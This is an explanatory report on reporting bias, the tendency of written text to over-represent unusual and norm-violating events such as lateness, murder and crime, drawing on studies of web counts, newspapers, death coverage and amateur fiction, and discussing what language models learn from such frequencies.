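# Reporting bias toward unusual and norm-violating events in written text

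## What is reporting bias, and which norms can it distort?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. It matters to anyone who tries to learn about ordinary life from text. For example, Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked up phrases in Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, circa 2006, and found 368,922 occurrences of "was late" and 23,997 of "was on time".

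That is a ratio of about 15 to 1, and nobody thinks people are late that much more often than they are punctual. Part of the gap comes from counting exact strings, since "it was late" can refer to the hour and a punctual person may have "arrived promptly" instead. Gordon and Van Durme also give figures from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims, using a different mix of books, news, encyclopedia articles and blogs. Knext produced 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time. Because these claims are about people, they should mostly exclude references to the hour, though some may come from phrases like "the late senator", where "late" means dead (the paper gives no breakdown). Gordon and Van Durme attribute some of the extra distortion to the program's own filters. They also had no figures for how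 punctual people really are, so neither ratio measures the size of the bias, though its direction is hard to dispute.

Gordon and Van Durme apply the term to the outcomes of actions and the properties of things as well as to events. Google's teaching material for machine-learning developers extends it to any dataset. Book reviews on a website, for instance, come mostly from people who loved or hated the book, since lukewarm readers seldom post. Recent papers often illustrate reporting bias with breathing. People breathe constantly, but *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that breathing is so obvious that people rarely find it worth communicating. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) contrast it with murder, which people commit far less often but write about more.

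Reporting bias can mislead readers even when every report is true. If all 368,922 mentions of lateness were accurate, a reader could check each one, find no error, and still come away with a wrong idea of how punctual people are, because of what nobody wrote down. A fact-checker could remove a false claim, such as Knext's extracted claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, but would have no reason to remove "Dan was late on Tuesday" if Dan was late. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote about how true entries misled Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge written by hand. According to Douglas Lenat, who ran the project, Cyc at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in the database were famous.

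Gathering the text more carefully doesn't help much either. A surveyor who talks only to the first 200 customers to answer an email can fix the problem by choosing customers at random, but a random sample of everything ever written would still have reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues make this argument about image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. They see no reason for the share to rise in a bigger collection, since the people writing captions would leave out the same things.

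### What people do and what they approve of

People disapprove of lateness, so a report of someone turning up late bears on both how people behave and what others think of that behaviour. The everyday word "norm" covers both, but Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished them in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a given situation, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of in that situation. In their example of littering, the injunctive norm is that nearly everyone disapproves of it, while the descriptive norm in a particular car park depends on whether most people there litter anyway.

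A violation is an act that breaks an injunctive norm, and compliance is an act that follows one, usually without anyone remarking on it. Either can be common or rare. Dropping a flyer in a filthy car park, for example, may be both a violation and the usual thing to do. An event or trait can also be unusual without breaking a norm, as when a man has one leg. Reporting bias can favour things because they are unusual or because they are forbidden, and many of the events people write about are both.

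Cialdini and colleagues showed that the two norms can diverge in practice. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage that had no bins, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. The floor was clean during some shifts, and during others the researchers had littered it with wrappers and cigarette butts. In the clean garage 11% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 41% in the littered one. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but the visible evidence of what other people had done differed. That evidence had a larger effect when a member of the research team drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view (6% of visitors littered in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one).

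In a second experiment at an amusement park, Cialdini and colleagues expected that one handbill on a clean path would make people litter less by reminding them how clean the path was. Littering fell from 18% to 10%, but the drop was not statistically significant. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter on this literature, a 2021 replication again found that a dirty setting affects littering, but also that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule. If that holds up, seeing a single violation does less to remind people that violations are rare than the original theory predicted.

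The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes descriptive norms from social norms differently. According to a summary of her account in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a descriptive norm is a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it. A social norm, such as queuing, also requires them to believe that others think they ought to follow it. Because these beliefs are part of the norm, a text that gives people false expectations could change what they do and thereby change the norm itself. Cialdini's original definitions are simpler for this report's purpose because they separate what people do from what anyone believes about it, so one can ask whether a text gets the facts right.

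A text can convey the injunctive norm correctly and still distort the descriptive norm. Prominent signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to state that the park was losing 14 tons of petrified wood a year to theft, mostly in small pieces. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, accept that the claim was accurate. The signs also made the injunctive norm clear by describing the thefts as vandalism. But they didn't mention that fewer than 5% of visitors took anything. With roughly a million visitors a year, a small minority can take a great deal of wood, so a sign that gives only the tonnage makes theft look like the usual thing to do.

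To test how such wording affects behavior, the researchers placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and rotated four signs among them. When the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, 19 of 240 pieces disappeared (7.9%). When it simply asked visitors not to remove any, 5 of 300 did (1.7%). With two positively worded signs, one asking people to leave the wood and one saying that the vast majority of past visitors had, the rates were 5.3% and 5.0%. The counts are small, and no path was left without a sign, so the experiment can't show that the first sign raised theft above its normal level, only that the theft rate was higher with it than across the other three taken together. Park officials kept their old signs anyway, because visitors had told rangers that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal.

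Theft is a behaviour, but the claim about reporting bias concerns what people come to believe. A school programme cited in the same paper is better evidence for that claim. Junior-high pupils practised refusing drinks that classmates pressed on them. They presumably understood that they should refuse, but afterwards they also thought drinking was more common among their peers than they had before.

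Complaints about late colleagues can mislead in the same way. A reader can correctly infer from a single complaint that people disapprove of lateness. A thousand complaints are stronger evidence of that disapproval, but they still don't show how many colleagues arrived on time.

### What different learners take from text

How much damage this does depends on the reader. Human readers pick up stated judgments ("typical, late again") and a rough sense of how often something is mentioned, and they can check both against their own experience of other people. Someone who has worked in an office already knows whether colleagues usually arrive on time. The check is weaker when readers lack relevant experience, as with the park visitors, who didn't know what a million earlier visitors had done. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on an extreme case, in which blind people's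 beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the patchy information about colour in sighted people's speech.

A program such as Knext turns each sentence into a general claim and counts how often each claim occurs, leaving users to treat a high count as a sign of truth. Gordon and Van Durme call this reasoning intuitively sensible but give grounds for distrusting it. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of Knext's claims, judges rated claims found at least twice above those found once, but further occurrences did not improve the ratings. The claim that a person may be late also doesn't record whether anyone minded. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren remark that people easily confuse descriptive norms, or what is typically done, with injunctive norms, or what is approved, because the two often coincide. A program that assumed they coincide and had only counts to use would infer that lateness is common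 and therefore acceptable. It would derive a false injunctive norm from a false descriptive one, even though the text never misstated the injunctive norm.

A language model is a system that learns patterns for predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to a guessing game. The model receives a passage from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The procedure repeats this billions of times. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses of which people or another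 model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers. These later stages change how the model responds, but its knowledge comes largely from pretraining.

Frequencies matter because the procedure penalizes each guess by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the text. If only "late" and "on time" ever followed "was" in the web counts above, the best possible predictor would give "late" a probability of 368,922 / (368,922 + 23,997), or about 94%. That is the correct probability for what people write, but it would be a mistake to read it as how often people arrive late.

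There is good experimental evidence that the make-up of training text affects how models perform. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train models from scratch on four collections of text, then gave them ten standard tests. Models scored better on a test when the word frequencies in their training collection were closer to those in the test. All four collections contained nearly all of the tests' vocabulary, so their vocabularies differed mainly in how often the relevant words occurred. Other differences between the collections could also have affected the scores, but Kim and colleagues also filtered a single collection to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven target tests. With the amount of training held fixed, accuracy rose on those tests, while four other tests showed no such trend. Frequency seems to matter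 for facts too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a 2025 analysis of a model called OLMo, found that the number of times a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it.

Neither result is about everyday conduct, and a model does not necessarily treat what its text mentions most as what happens most. Real models predict from long contexts. "Sorry, I was" and "Most people get to work" match different parts of the training text, and some of what follows the second will be plain statements about what most people do. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects, a subject on which writers tend to mention the exceptions. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated the skew in their text. The much larger models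 tested in this paper, including GPT-3 and PaLM, overcame some of it.

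## Why do people write about the unusual and the forbidden?

Reporting bias has at least three causes. The first is economy, because writers leave out what they expect readers to infer. The second is interest, because writers prefer events that readers will want to hear about. The third is selection, because editors and audiences favour some of what people have written over the rest. All three make murder more prominent in text, since it is hard to infer, absorbing to read about and easy to sell. But they have different effects on what a reader can learn about norms, so it helps to distinguish them.

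### Leaving out what readers can infer

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following four groups of maxims. Speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), stay relevant (relation), be clear (manner), and give as much information as the conversation requires but no more (quantity).

The "no more" part explains why routine acts go unmentioned. Anyone who hears that John went shopping will assume that he paid, because paying belongs to the script for shopping, meaning the usual sequence of events in a familiar activity. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, cite a 1979 study in which people recalling stories about scripted activities had trouble telling which actions the story had mentioned and which it had only implied. If readers supply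 the payment anyway, a writer saves words by omitting it and loses nothing. The mention probability of paying is low precisely because people pay so regularly. (Some researchers have turned the maxim into a formal model, so that a program can try to recover what writers left out.)

Grice himself had doubts about his rule against saying too much, since extra information doesn't obviously stop anyone from being understood. Speakers also break it often. They ask for "the red cup" when there is only one cup on the table, and listeners usually tolerate the extra word or even find it helpful. But an adjective adds only a word, while a full account of a shopping trip could fill pages. Economy therefore explains missing events better than it explains missing adjectives.

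Writers' tendency to leave out what readers would assume anyway is a poor explanation for the attention people give to violations. In a filthy car park where most visitors drop their handbills on the ground, a writer has little more reason to mention the littering than to mention that a shopper paid. That tendency alone would lead writers to omit common violations along with common compliance.

### What makes an event worth telling

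The psychologist Jerome Bruner described stories in terms of "canonicity and breach". A story worth telling needs a familiar script and a departure from it, and "John went to the shop and paid" has only the script. The departure may break a rule, as when John walks out without paying, or just be a surprise, as when the cashier turns out to be an old classmate.

Most turns in a conversation last a sentence or less, so anyone who wants to tell a story needs an event that justifies speaking for longer. In *Ordinary events*, the linguist William Labov (2014) calls such an event reportable. He treats reportability as the product of how rare an event is and how much it affects the welfare of the people involved. He doesn't quantify either factor, but if reportability is literally a product, neither factor is enough alone. A theft or an assault is usually both rare and consequential. It also gives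 people someone to blame, and Labov observes that stories of conflict, violence, sickness and death are normally concerned with who was responsible.

Good news can also be worth reporting, so people's interest isn't limited to wrongdoing. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times in the same web counts they used for lateness, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

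Rare events are also harder to believe. According to Labov, narrators deal with this by explaining what led to the event, then what led to that, until they reach something so ordinary that nobody would ask why it happened. This brings ordinary conduct into the story. In his example, Ellen Laidlaw, a 69-year-old Scottish woman, describes her father's death. Her mother had put her sick husband in a garden chair because it was a fine afternoon, gone shopping, and returned on the same bus that had taken her in. She took off her coat, hung it up, put away her shopping bag and made coffee. Then she shook her husband to ask if he wanted some, and he fell off the settee, dead.

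Nobody would ask why she had put him outside on a fine afternoon, so the story can begin there. The hurried shopping trip shows that she had not neglected him. Hanging up the coat explains nothing about the death, but Labov thinks such details slow the story and build tension, much as a film director lingers on someone unlocking a door before an attack.

Stories do record compliance, then, but often because something terrible is about to happen or because someone might be blamed for it. People don't tell stories about the other afternoons when Laidlaw's mother came home, made coffee and found her husband awake. Labov adds that many stories about conflict pit a protagonist who follows all the community's norms against an antagonist who breaks them. Like complaints about lateness, such stories are better evidence of what people approve of than of how often they comply.

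### What audiences and editors select

Even if writers recorded events evenly, audiences and editors could still skew what circulates. Some of the best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait in the 2010s. Its editors tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random and counting the clicks. In one trial, a story about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage had one headline about the Supreme Court making millions of people happy and another about people someday being embarrassed that the ban had ever existed.

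For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these trials, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Removing the trials in which the headline did not vary left 12,448, with about 53,700 headlines and 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated how each kind affected the click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

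These are relative changes. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The effect on any one headline is small, but an editor who always ran the winning headline would repeat it across many stories. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and the headlines it tested still contained more positive words (2.83% of all words) than negative ones (2.62%).

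The headlines in each trial were for the same story, so the experiment measures the effect of wording. It doesn't show that people prefer stories about bad events, and it gives little support to the idea that they seek out norm violations. Words with moral content lowered the click-through rate and weakened the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness did, but fear reduced clicks and the result for anger was inconclusive. An exploratory analysis did link outrage and disapproval to more clicks.

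The results might be different for what people share. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, and they suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share. Headline trials also don't cover the earlier stage in which journalists decide which events to report. To measure that selection, researchers have to compare the news with independent records of what happened.

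### Where economy and interest disagree

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about reporting bias, which they illustrate with examples but don't test systematically. The examples still help to distinguish explanations based on economy from those based on interest.

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. They mention "a man with one leg" or "a blue pencil", but seldom a man with two legs or a yellow pencil. Nobody says that they paid for a book and then owned it. Someone might say that they crashed their car and it was totalled, because not every crash destroys the car.
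2. People report things they value even when those things are unsurprising. An account of forest fires in California will cover the homes destroyed and the people hurt, and will probably say less about the deer. Someone describing a new acquaintance may mention brown hair, although it is extremely common.
3. People leave out unusual things that are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little to report.
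4. The bias differs between genres. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes, while a tabloid and a business newspaper each over-report other things.
5. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in text because people are born with it or learn it before they learn to speak. Examples include the facts that solid objects keep their shape and that people can't walk through walls.

The bias toward the unusual has limits, because writers also mention ordinary things that people value and leave out trivial oddities. If economy were all that mattered, writers would skip brown hair and report the scratch, since a reader could guess the hair colour but not the scratch. Labov's definition accounts better for both limits, because the scratch is rare but affects nobody's welfare, while the loss of a home matters a great deal even when a fire destroys many homes.

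The limit is only partial. Gordon and Van Durme found more references to brown hair (594,997) than to red (382,989), but red hair was still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would suggest.

The same reasoning should apply to norms. People will write about compliance when they care about the outcome, as when a newspaper reports that an election was peaceful. Many violations, such as crossing an empty street against the lights, will go unreported because they are trivial. If so, text probably exaggerates the frequency of serious violations much more than that of minor ones, which it could even understate.

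### Why plain statements of compliance can mislead

Searching for sentences that say someone complied may not correct this bias, because Kravtchenko and Demberg found that such a sentence can make readers think the person complies less often. They wrote 24 short stories about familiar activities. In one, John often goes to a nearby grocery store, and after one trip his roommate Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers gave the same rating after seeing the story without Susan's remark. The average rating across the stories was 85.79 without such a remark and 72.37 with it.

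Readers apparently wondered why Susan would mention the payment and concluded that John doesn't always pay. Kravtchenko and Demberg call this an atypicality inference. Their control conditions support the explanation. When the story began by saying that John was broke and didn't usually pay, readers learned something new from the remark, and the rating barely changed (48 without it, 45.71 with it). When Susan said instead that John had bought some apples, which shoppers may or may not do, readers did not lower their estimate of how often he buys apples.

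An exclamation mark can signal surprise, so Kravtchenko and Demberg repeated the experiment with "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." The rating fell by a similar amount, from 84.71 to 73.84. With a plain full stop, it fell only from 85.59 to 80.30, still a statistically significant drop. Each version had 700 participants. Most written statements of compliance end in a full stop, so the drop of about five points is probably a better guide to ordinary prose than the drop of 13.

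The ratings don't show what individual readers were thinking, and a follow-up study, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, notes that readers weren't asked in the earlier experiments. Some may have decided that Susan was an odd speaker, or that she was about to add something more interesting, such as that John had paid in euros. Also, the questions were about John's habits, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind about shoppers in general.

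Even so, plain statements of compliance can mislead in two ways. If writers mention a payment mainly when somebody might have doubted it, a collection of sentences saying that people paid will overrepresent people with a history of not paying. Readers may also take the mention as a sign that payment was unusual for that person, which adds to the distortion.

The second problem depends on what the reader already knows. The more routine an act was, the more mentioning it tended to lower the rating, while mentioning an act that readers considered uncommon tended to raise it. A learner who knew nothing about shops would presumably treat "he paid the cashier" as evidence that shoppers pay, but someone who already knows the norm is more likely to suspect an exception.

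### People who present their lives as ordinary

People may not always look for something unusual to tell. In *On doing “being ordinary”*, the sociologist Harvey Sacks (1985), who studied stories told in conversation, described being ordinary as a job that people do every day. On this view, people work to present their experience as much like anyone else's, and they may play down the dramatic parts.

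They can do this even when something extraordinary has happened. Gail Jefferson's *At first I thought* (2004) treats the phrase in its title as a device for normalizing extraordinary events. A witness to a shooting might say, "At first I thought it was a car backfiring," which presents her as someone who first assumed the ordinary explanation, as anybody would.

If Sacks is right, interest has less influence on what people report than Bruner's account suggests, because people have a reason to hold back as well as a reason to impress. Labov's point that dramatic stories are harder to believe is another reason for restraint. But the witness still tells people about the shooting, and she probably wouldn't have mentioned the noise if it had been a car. Her restraint affects how she describes the event more than whether she reports it.

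The argument weakens the explanation from economy even less. Someone who says nothing much happened today presents her day as ordinary without mentioning that she queued, paid for her lunch and arrived on time. A listener who didn't already know what an ordinary day involves would learn almost nothing about it. Selection is largely unaffected too, since an editor can put an alarming headline on the most modest account. Sacks studied conversation, so it is unclear how far the same restraint applies to people who write for strangers, especially anonymously.

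## How far do news, fiction and forum posts depart from everyday conduct?

People write about murder a great deal, though they may play down their experiences in conversation. In the web counts that Gordon and Van Durme used for lateness, "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times, even though people breathe and hug far more often than they murder.

It is much harder to say how far out of proportion they are, partly because a string of letters can have several meanings. The same table lists 984,613 occurrences of "inhaled" and 168,985 of "exhaled", a ratio of nearly six to one, although people breathe out as often as they breathe in. The gap is probably due less to writers' interest in inhaling than to the use of "inhaled" as an adjective, which is common on medical websites in phrases like "inhaled steroids". The counts from Knext, a program that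 turns sentences into general claims, cover things that a person may do, which should exclude most of these phrases. Knext found 5,617 instances of inhaling and 4,052 of exhaling, a ratio of only 1.4.

Knext also extracted more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murdering (16,890), the reverse of the web counts. This is partly because it discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. Its sources also include many old novels, where "she breathed" can mean "she whispered".

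Repetition distorts the counts too. Websites copy each other's text, especially song lyrics, and the film title *True Lies* appeared so often that Knext extracted the claim that lies may be true. Thousands of pages may discuss a single murder, but a single hug rarely gets more than one mention. A count of mentions therefore can't give the mention probability, the chance that anyone writes about an event at all.

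The biggest obstacle to measuring this gap is that nobody knows how often most acts, such as hugging, happen. Gordon and Van Durme get around this by using a few cases where the true proportions are known or easy to guess. Nearly everyone has one head and one gallbladder, but heads appear about 1,100 times as often as gallbladders after words like "my" and "her" in the web text. Every Academy Award winner must first be nominated, and most nominees lose, yet "won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times.

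They also compared mentions of crashes with US transport statistics for 2006. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

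Mile for mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Per crash, planes received about 18,000 times as many mentions as cars. This last figure is rough, because the web pages discuss crashes from every country and decade, while the statistics cover one country in one year. The counts also can't separate the effects of the two things that Labov thinks make an event worth telling, because plane crashes are rare and can also kill hundreds of people at once.

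### Crime in newspapers

Crime is a better test, because the police keep records of it and almost every crime breaks an injunctive norm. In an early study, *Bias in the Newspaper Reporting of Crime News*, Ditton and Duffy (1983) examined newspapers in Strathclyde, a region with more than half of Scotland's population. They compared the crime reports in 116 issues of six newspapers from March 1981 with official figures for the same month. The papers gave 6.5% of their news space to crime but reported only 0.25% of the recorded crimes and court cases. They underrepresented crimes of dishonesty and minor offences, and substantially overrepresented violent and sexual offences.

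In a more recent study, *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, Dailey and Wenger (2016) compared the number of stories about each type of crime in six American newspapers in March 2014 with the FBI's figures for an average month. They chose papers that cover cities with very high or very low crime rates for their size. The table below adds up their results for all six papers.

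| Crime | Stories | Recorded crimes | Recorded crimes per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 64 | 46 | 0.7 |
| Rape | 12 | 210 | 18 |
| Robbery | 27 | 891 | 33 |
| Aggravated assault | 33 | 1,863 | 56 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 10 | 1,515 | 152 |
| Larceny (other theft) | 32 | 5,060 | 158 |
| Burglary | 12 | 2,612 | 218 |

Per crime, murder received about 24 times as many stories as rape, 46 times as many as robbery, 79 times as many as aggravated assault and 220 times as many as larceny. The news therefore overrepresents some violent crimes much more than others. Aggravated assault is a serious violent crime, but these papers ran one story for every 56 assaults.

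The ratios are approximate. The FBI figures are based on the assumption that crime is constant through the year, those for Camden, New Jersey, come from 2011, and some counties had no figures. Stories can also outnumber the crimes they describe, since a newspaper may report an arrest and then the court case. The *El Paso Times* ran 14 stories about murder in a month when the FBI average for its area was one. The *Flint Journal* ran none about new murders, but eight of its 11 court stories were about the trial for an old one. Police records are also incomplete, because many victims never contact the police. Murders are less likely to be missed than thefts, so complete records would probably make the contrast between the two even larger.

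Dailey and Wenger also found no sign that papers in more dangerous places print more about crime. Among American cities with at least half a million people, Detroit had the highest crime rate and El Paso had the lowest. During the month, the *Detroit Free Press* ran 82 stories about crime and justice and the *El Paso Times* ran 97. Judged by these counts, El Paso would seem slightly more dangerous. Dailey and Wenger suggest that where crime is commonplace, an ordinary case is no longer news. If they are right, reporting bias hides differences between groups as well as inflating the frequency of violations, because the mention probability of a violation falls as the violation becomes more common.

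Some of the selection happens before an editor sees anything. About 65% of the stories relied on a single source, and police officers were by far the most common source in every paper. Newspapers therefore choose from the crimes the police tell them about, which are only some of the crimes victims report. Most of the stories, including all 35 in the *Flint Journal*, also treated each crime as an isolated event, so readers could learn little about whether a burglary was typical.

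Dailey and Wenger conclude that newspapers greatly underreport nonviolent crimes such as theft. This is true relative to murder, but newspapers still overreport theft relative to paying for things, which is the comparison that matters for norms. The *Detroit Free Press* ran three stories about larceny in a month with an average of 1,432 recorded cases, or about one story for every 480 thefts. People in Detroit must have paid for things millions of times that month, and presumably nobody wrote a news story about any of those purchases. Text would underrepresent a minor violation relative to compliance only if people were more willing to write about an act of compliance than about a violation, and for theft they clearly aren't.

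### Causes of death in the news

The best-known recent figures on news coverage come from *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu for Our World in Data. It compares what Americans died of in 2023 with what the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website wrote about. They used the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of deaths that year. For each cause, they divided its share of the articles by its share of the deaths.

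Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics, though Fox News wrote somewhat more about homicide and the *New York Times* somewhat more about terrorism.

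The ratio for terrorism depends on a very small number of deaths. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. If they had killed 32 and the newspaper had published the same articles, the ratio would have been half as large. The articles also covered far more than those 16 deaths. In *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a separate account of the method, Acisu (2025) lists the search terms, which include "hostage", "extremism" and "car bomb", and confirms that the count of coverage includes terrorism in conflicts. Articles about Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel, the hostage-taking and the aftermath would therefore have counted as coverage of terrorism, even though the death count excluded people killed in Israel.

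The figure of 43 for homicide has a similar problem. The search terms for homicide include "assault", "shooting", "domestic violence" and "violent crime", so an article that used the word "crime" twice and "assault" once would qualify even if nobody had died. The ratio therefore compares coverage of violent crime with deaths from homicide alone, and it probably overstates how much the paper exaggerates killing. The searches for diseases were also broad, since an article about insulin prices counted as coverage of diabetes. But broad search terms probably inflated the homicide figure more, because nonfatal violence is so common.

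Acisu kept only articles that mentioned a cause of death more than once, which removed some of the few newspaper reports of ordinary deaths. Including single mentions would have raised the small shares of strokes, cancer, and kidney and liver disease, mostly because obituaries name the cause of death only once. Leaving them out was sensible, since a passing mention is hardly coverage, but a program that counts every sentence would count "she died of a stroke" the same as any other report.

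None of this changes the main result. When Acisu repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 received more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was still much closer to coverage in the three original outlets than to the distribution of deaths. Our World in Data also cites earlier research that found changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

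It is less clear what these figures show about norms. Having heart disease violates no norm, but the disease is also slow and familiar, which could explain the entire contrast with homicide. Accidents are a more useful comparison because they are as sudden as homicide and often as gruesome, but usually nobody intended any harm. They caused 7.8% of the deaths and received 9.7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, which is close to proportionate. Some of the gap between that and homicide's ratio of 43 must come from the broad search for homicide, and some from homicides being rarer, but the gap is so large that deliberate wrongdoing itself probably attracts coverage beyond what sudden death does.

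The skew may also depend on the medium. *Crime, Crime News, and Crime Views* (1984) compared police records with newspaper and television coverage in New Orleans over three months of 1978, and found that newspapers and television differed more than one might expect. Figures from newspapers therefore may not apply to broadcasts, let alone to books or blogs.

### Routine behaviour in amateur fiction

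Fast, McGrath and colleagues (2016) argue in *Augur* that fiction is a surprisingly good source on ordinary conduct, even though novelists have no duty to report what happened. They wanted to build software that could guess what someone was doing from the objects nearby, so that a phone could silence itself during a meeting, for example. This requires a huge stock of facts about everyday behaviour, which they took from Wattpad, a website where amateurs post stories. Their collection contains 600,000 stories by more than 500,000 writers, totalling well over a billion words across 23 genres, including romance and urban fantasy.

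The program Augur searches for phrases in which a person does something ("he opens the fridge") and counts which objects the writer mentions within about 50 words. It gives a high score to activity-object pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance. People look at everything, so looking is weak evidence of which objects are nearby, whereas typing is good evidence of a computer. Augur links 54,075 activities to 13,843 objects and places.

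Much of what Augur found is mundane. Characters eat 49,347 times, buy things 32,240 times, pay 23,405 times and buckle their seat belts 203 times. Paying is among the activities that Augur links most closely with ordering coffee. These mentions of routine acts are a problem for a simple version of the argument from economy. But the stories don't record every payment either. If the collection has between one and two billion words, the phrase for paying appears about once in every 40,000 to 80,000 words, or roughly once per novel, and the characters presumably buy things more often than that.

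Fast and colleagues had no records of what people really do around objects such as pianos and clocks, so they asked people to estimate. They chose 100 objects at random and took the ten activities that Augur associated most strongly with each. Five paid workers imagined a random person being near the object 100 times and divided those occasions among the ten activities. The researchers then compared Augur's frequencies with the average of the five answers.

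Augur was within four percentage points of the human average for 84% of the activities, which is the figure Fast and colleagues emphasize. But its average error was 12.46 points, compared with 6.47 for an individual worker. Since each object had ten activities sharing 100 occasions, one would have to reassign about 62 of the 100 occasions to turn Augur's answer into the human one, compared with about 32 for a typical worker. Augur's estimates were usually close because most activities are rare in both sets of numbers, but its errors could be very large.

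Most of the large errors involved vague verbs rather than drama. People said that near a clock they would mostly check the time, while Augur put nearly all its weight on "look", because characters look at things constantly. It also gave more weight to getting into cars than to driving them, and to going to stores than to shopping in them. These differences reflect how writers describe actions and don't show that the characters behave oddly.

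A smaller group of errors did come from drama. Augur predicted that cats would spend nearly all their time hissing. When Fast and colleagues entered a phone call and a curse, its top prediction for what came next was that someone would throw the phone. Throwing a phone occurs 3,783 times in the stories and answering a call 4,847 times, though writers also describe answering in other words, and some of the throws may have been gentle tosses.

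Fast and colleagues conclude that fiction departs from life more in its plots and situations than in small actions. Characters face murder charges far more often than readers do, but once they are in court they behave much as real defendants would, and they don't draw swords. A formula makes the claim clearer. How often people do something overall depends on how often each situation arises and on what people do when it does:

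P(act) = Σ P(act | situation) × P(situation)

On their account, fiction badly distorts how often situations occur, P(situation), but is roughly accurate about how people act in them, P(act | situation). If so, people could still learn descriptive norms from stories, because those norms are specific to situations. For example, a reader could learn how people behave in court even if stories exaggerate how often people go there.

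The evidence for this is limited. The cats and the phones are exceptions, since they concern what happens once a cat or a phone is already in the scene. The workers' estimates aren't observations, and fiction may already have influenced the estimates of people who read a lot of it. More importantly, the test used activities associated with ordinary objects, such as parking on a street, and few of these involve breaking a rule. The account may be weakest on norms. A writer may describe a queue because someone is about to push in, and if so, pushing in would be more common in fictional queues than in real ones.

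Fast and colleagues also tested Augur on real life. A volunteer wore a camera for two hours while she walked, drove, bought groceries and did other everyday things. Augur detected 96% of the activities present in the images, and 71% of its guesses were correct. It did worse on sitting, partly because it predicted sitting whenever a tree appeared. The researchers remark that real people probably sit by trees less often than fictional ones. In a third test, using photographs people had posted as scenes from daily life, judges considered 94% of its guesses plausible. But a plausible activity can still be uncommon, so that test is weak evidence of how often people do these things.

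### Conflicts that people submit for judgment

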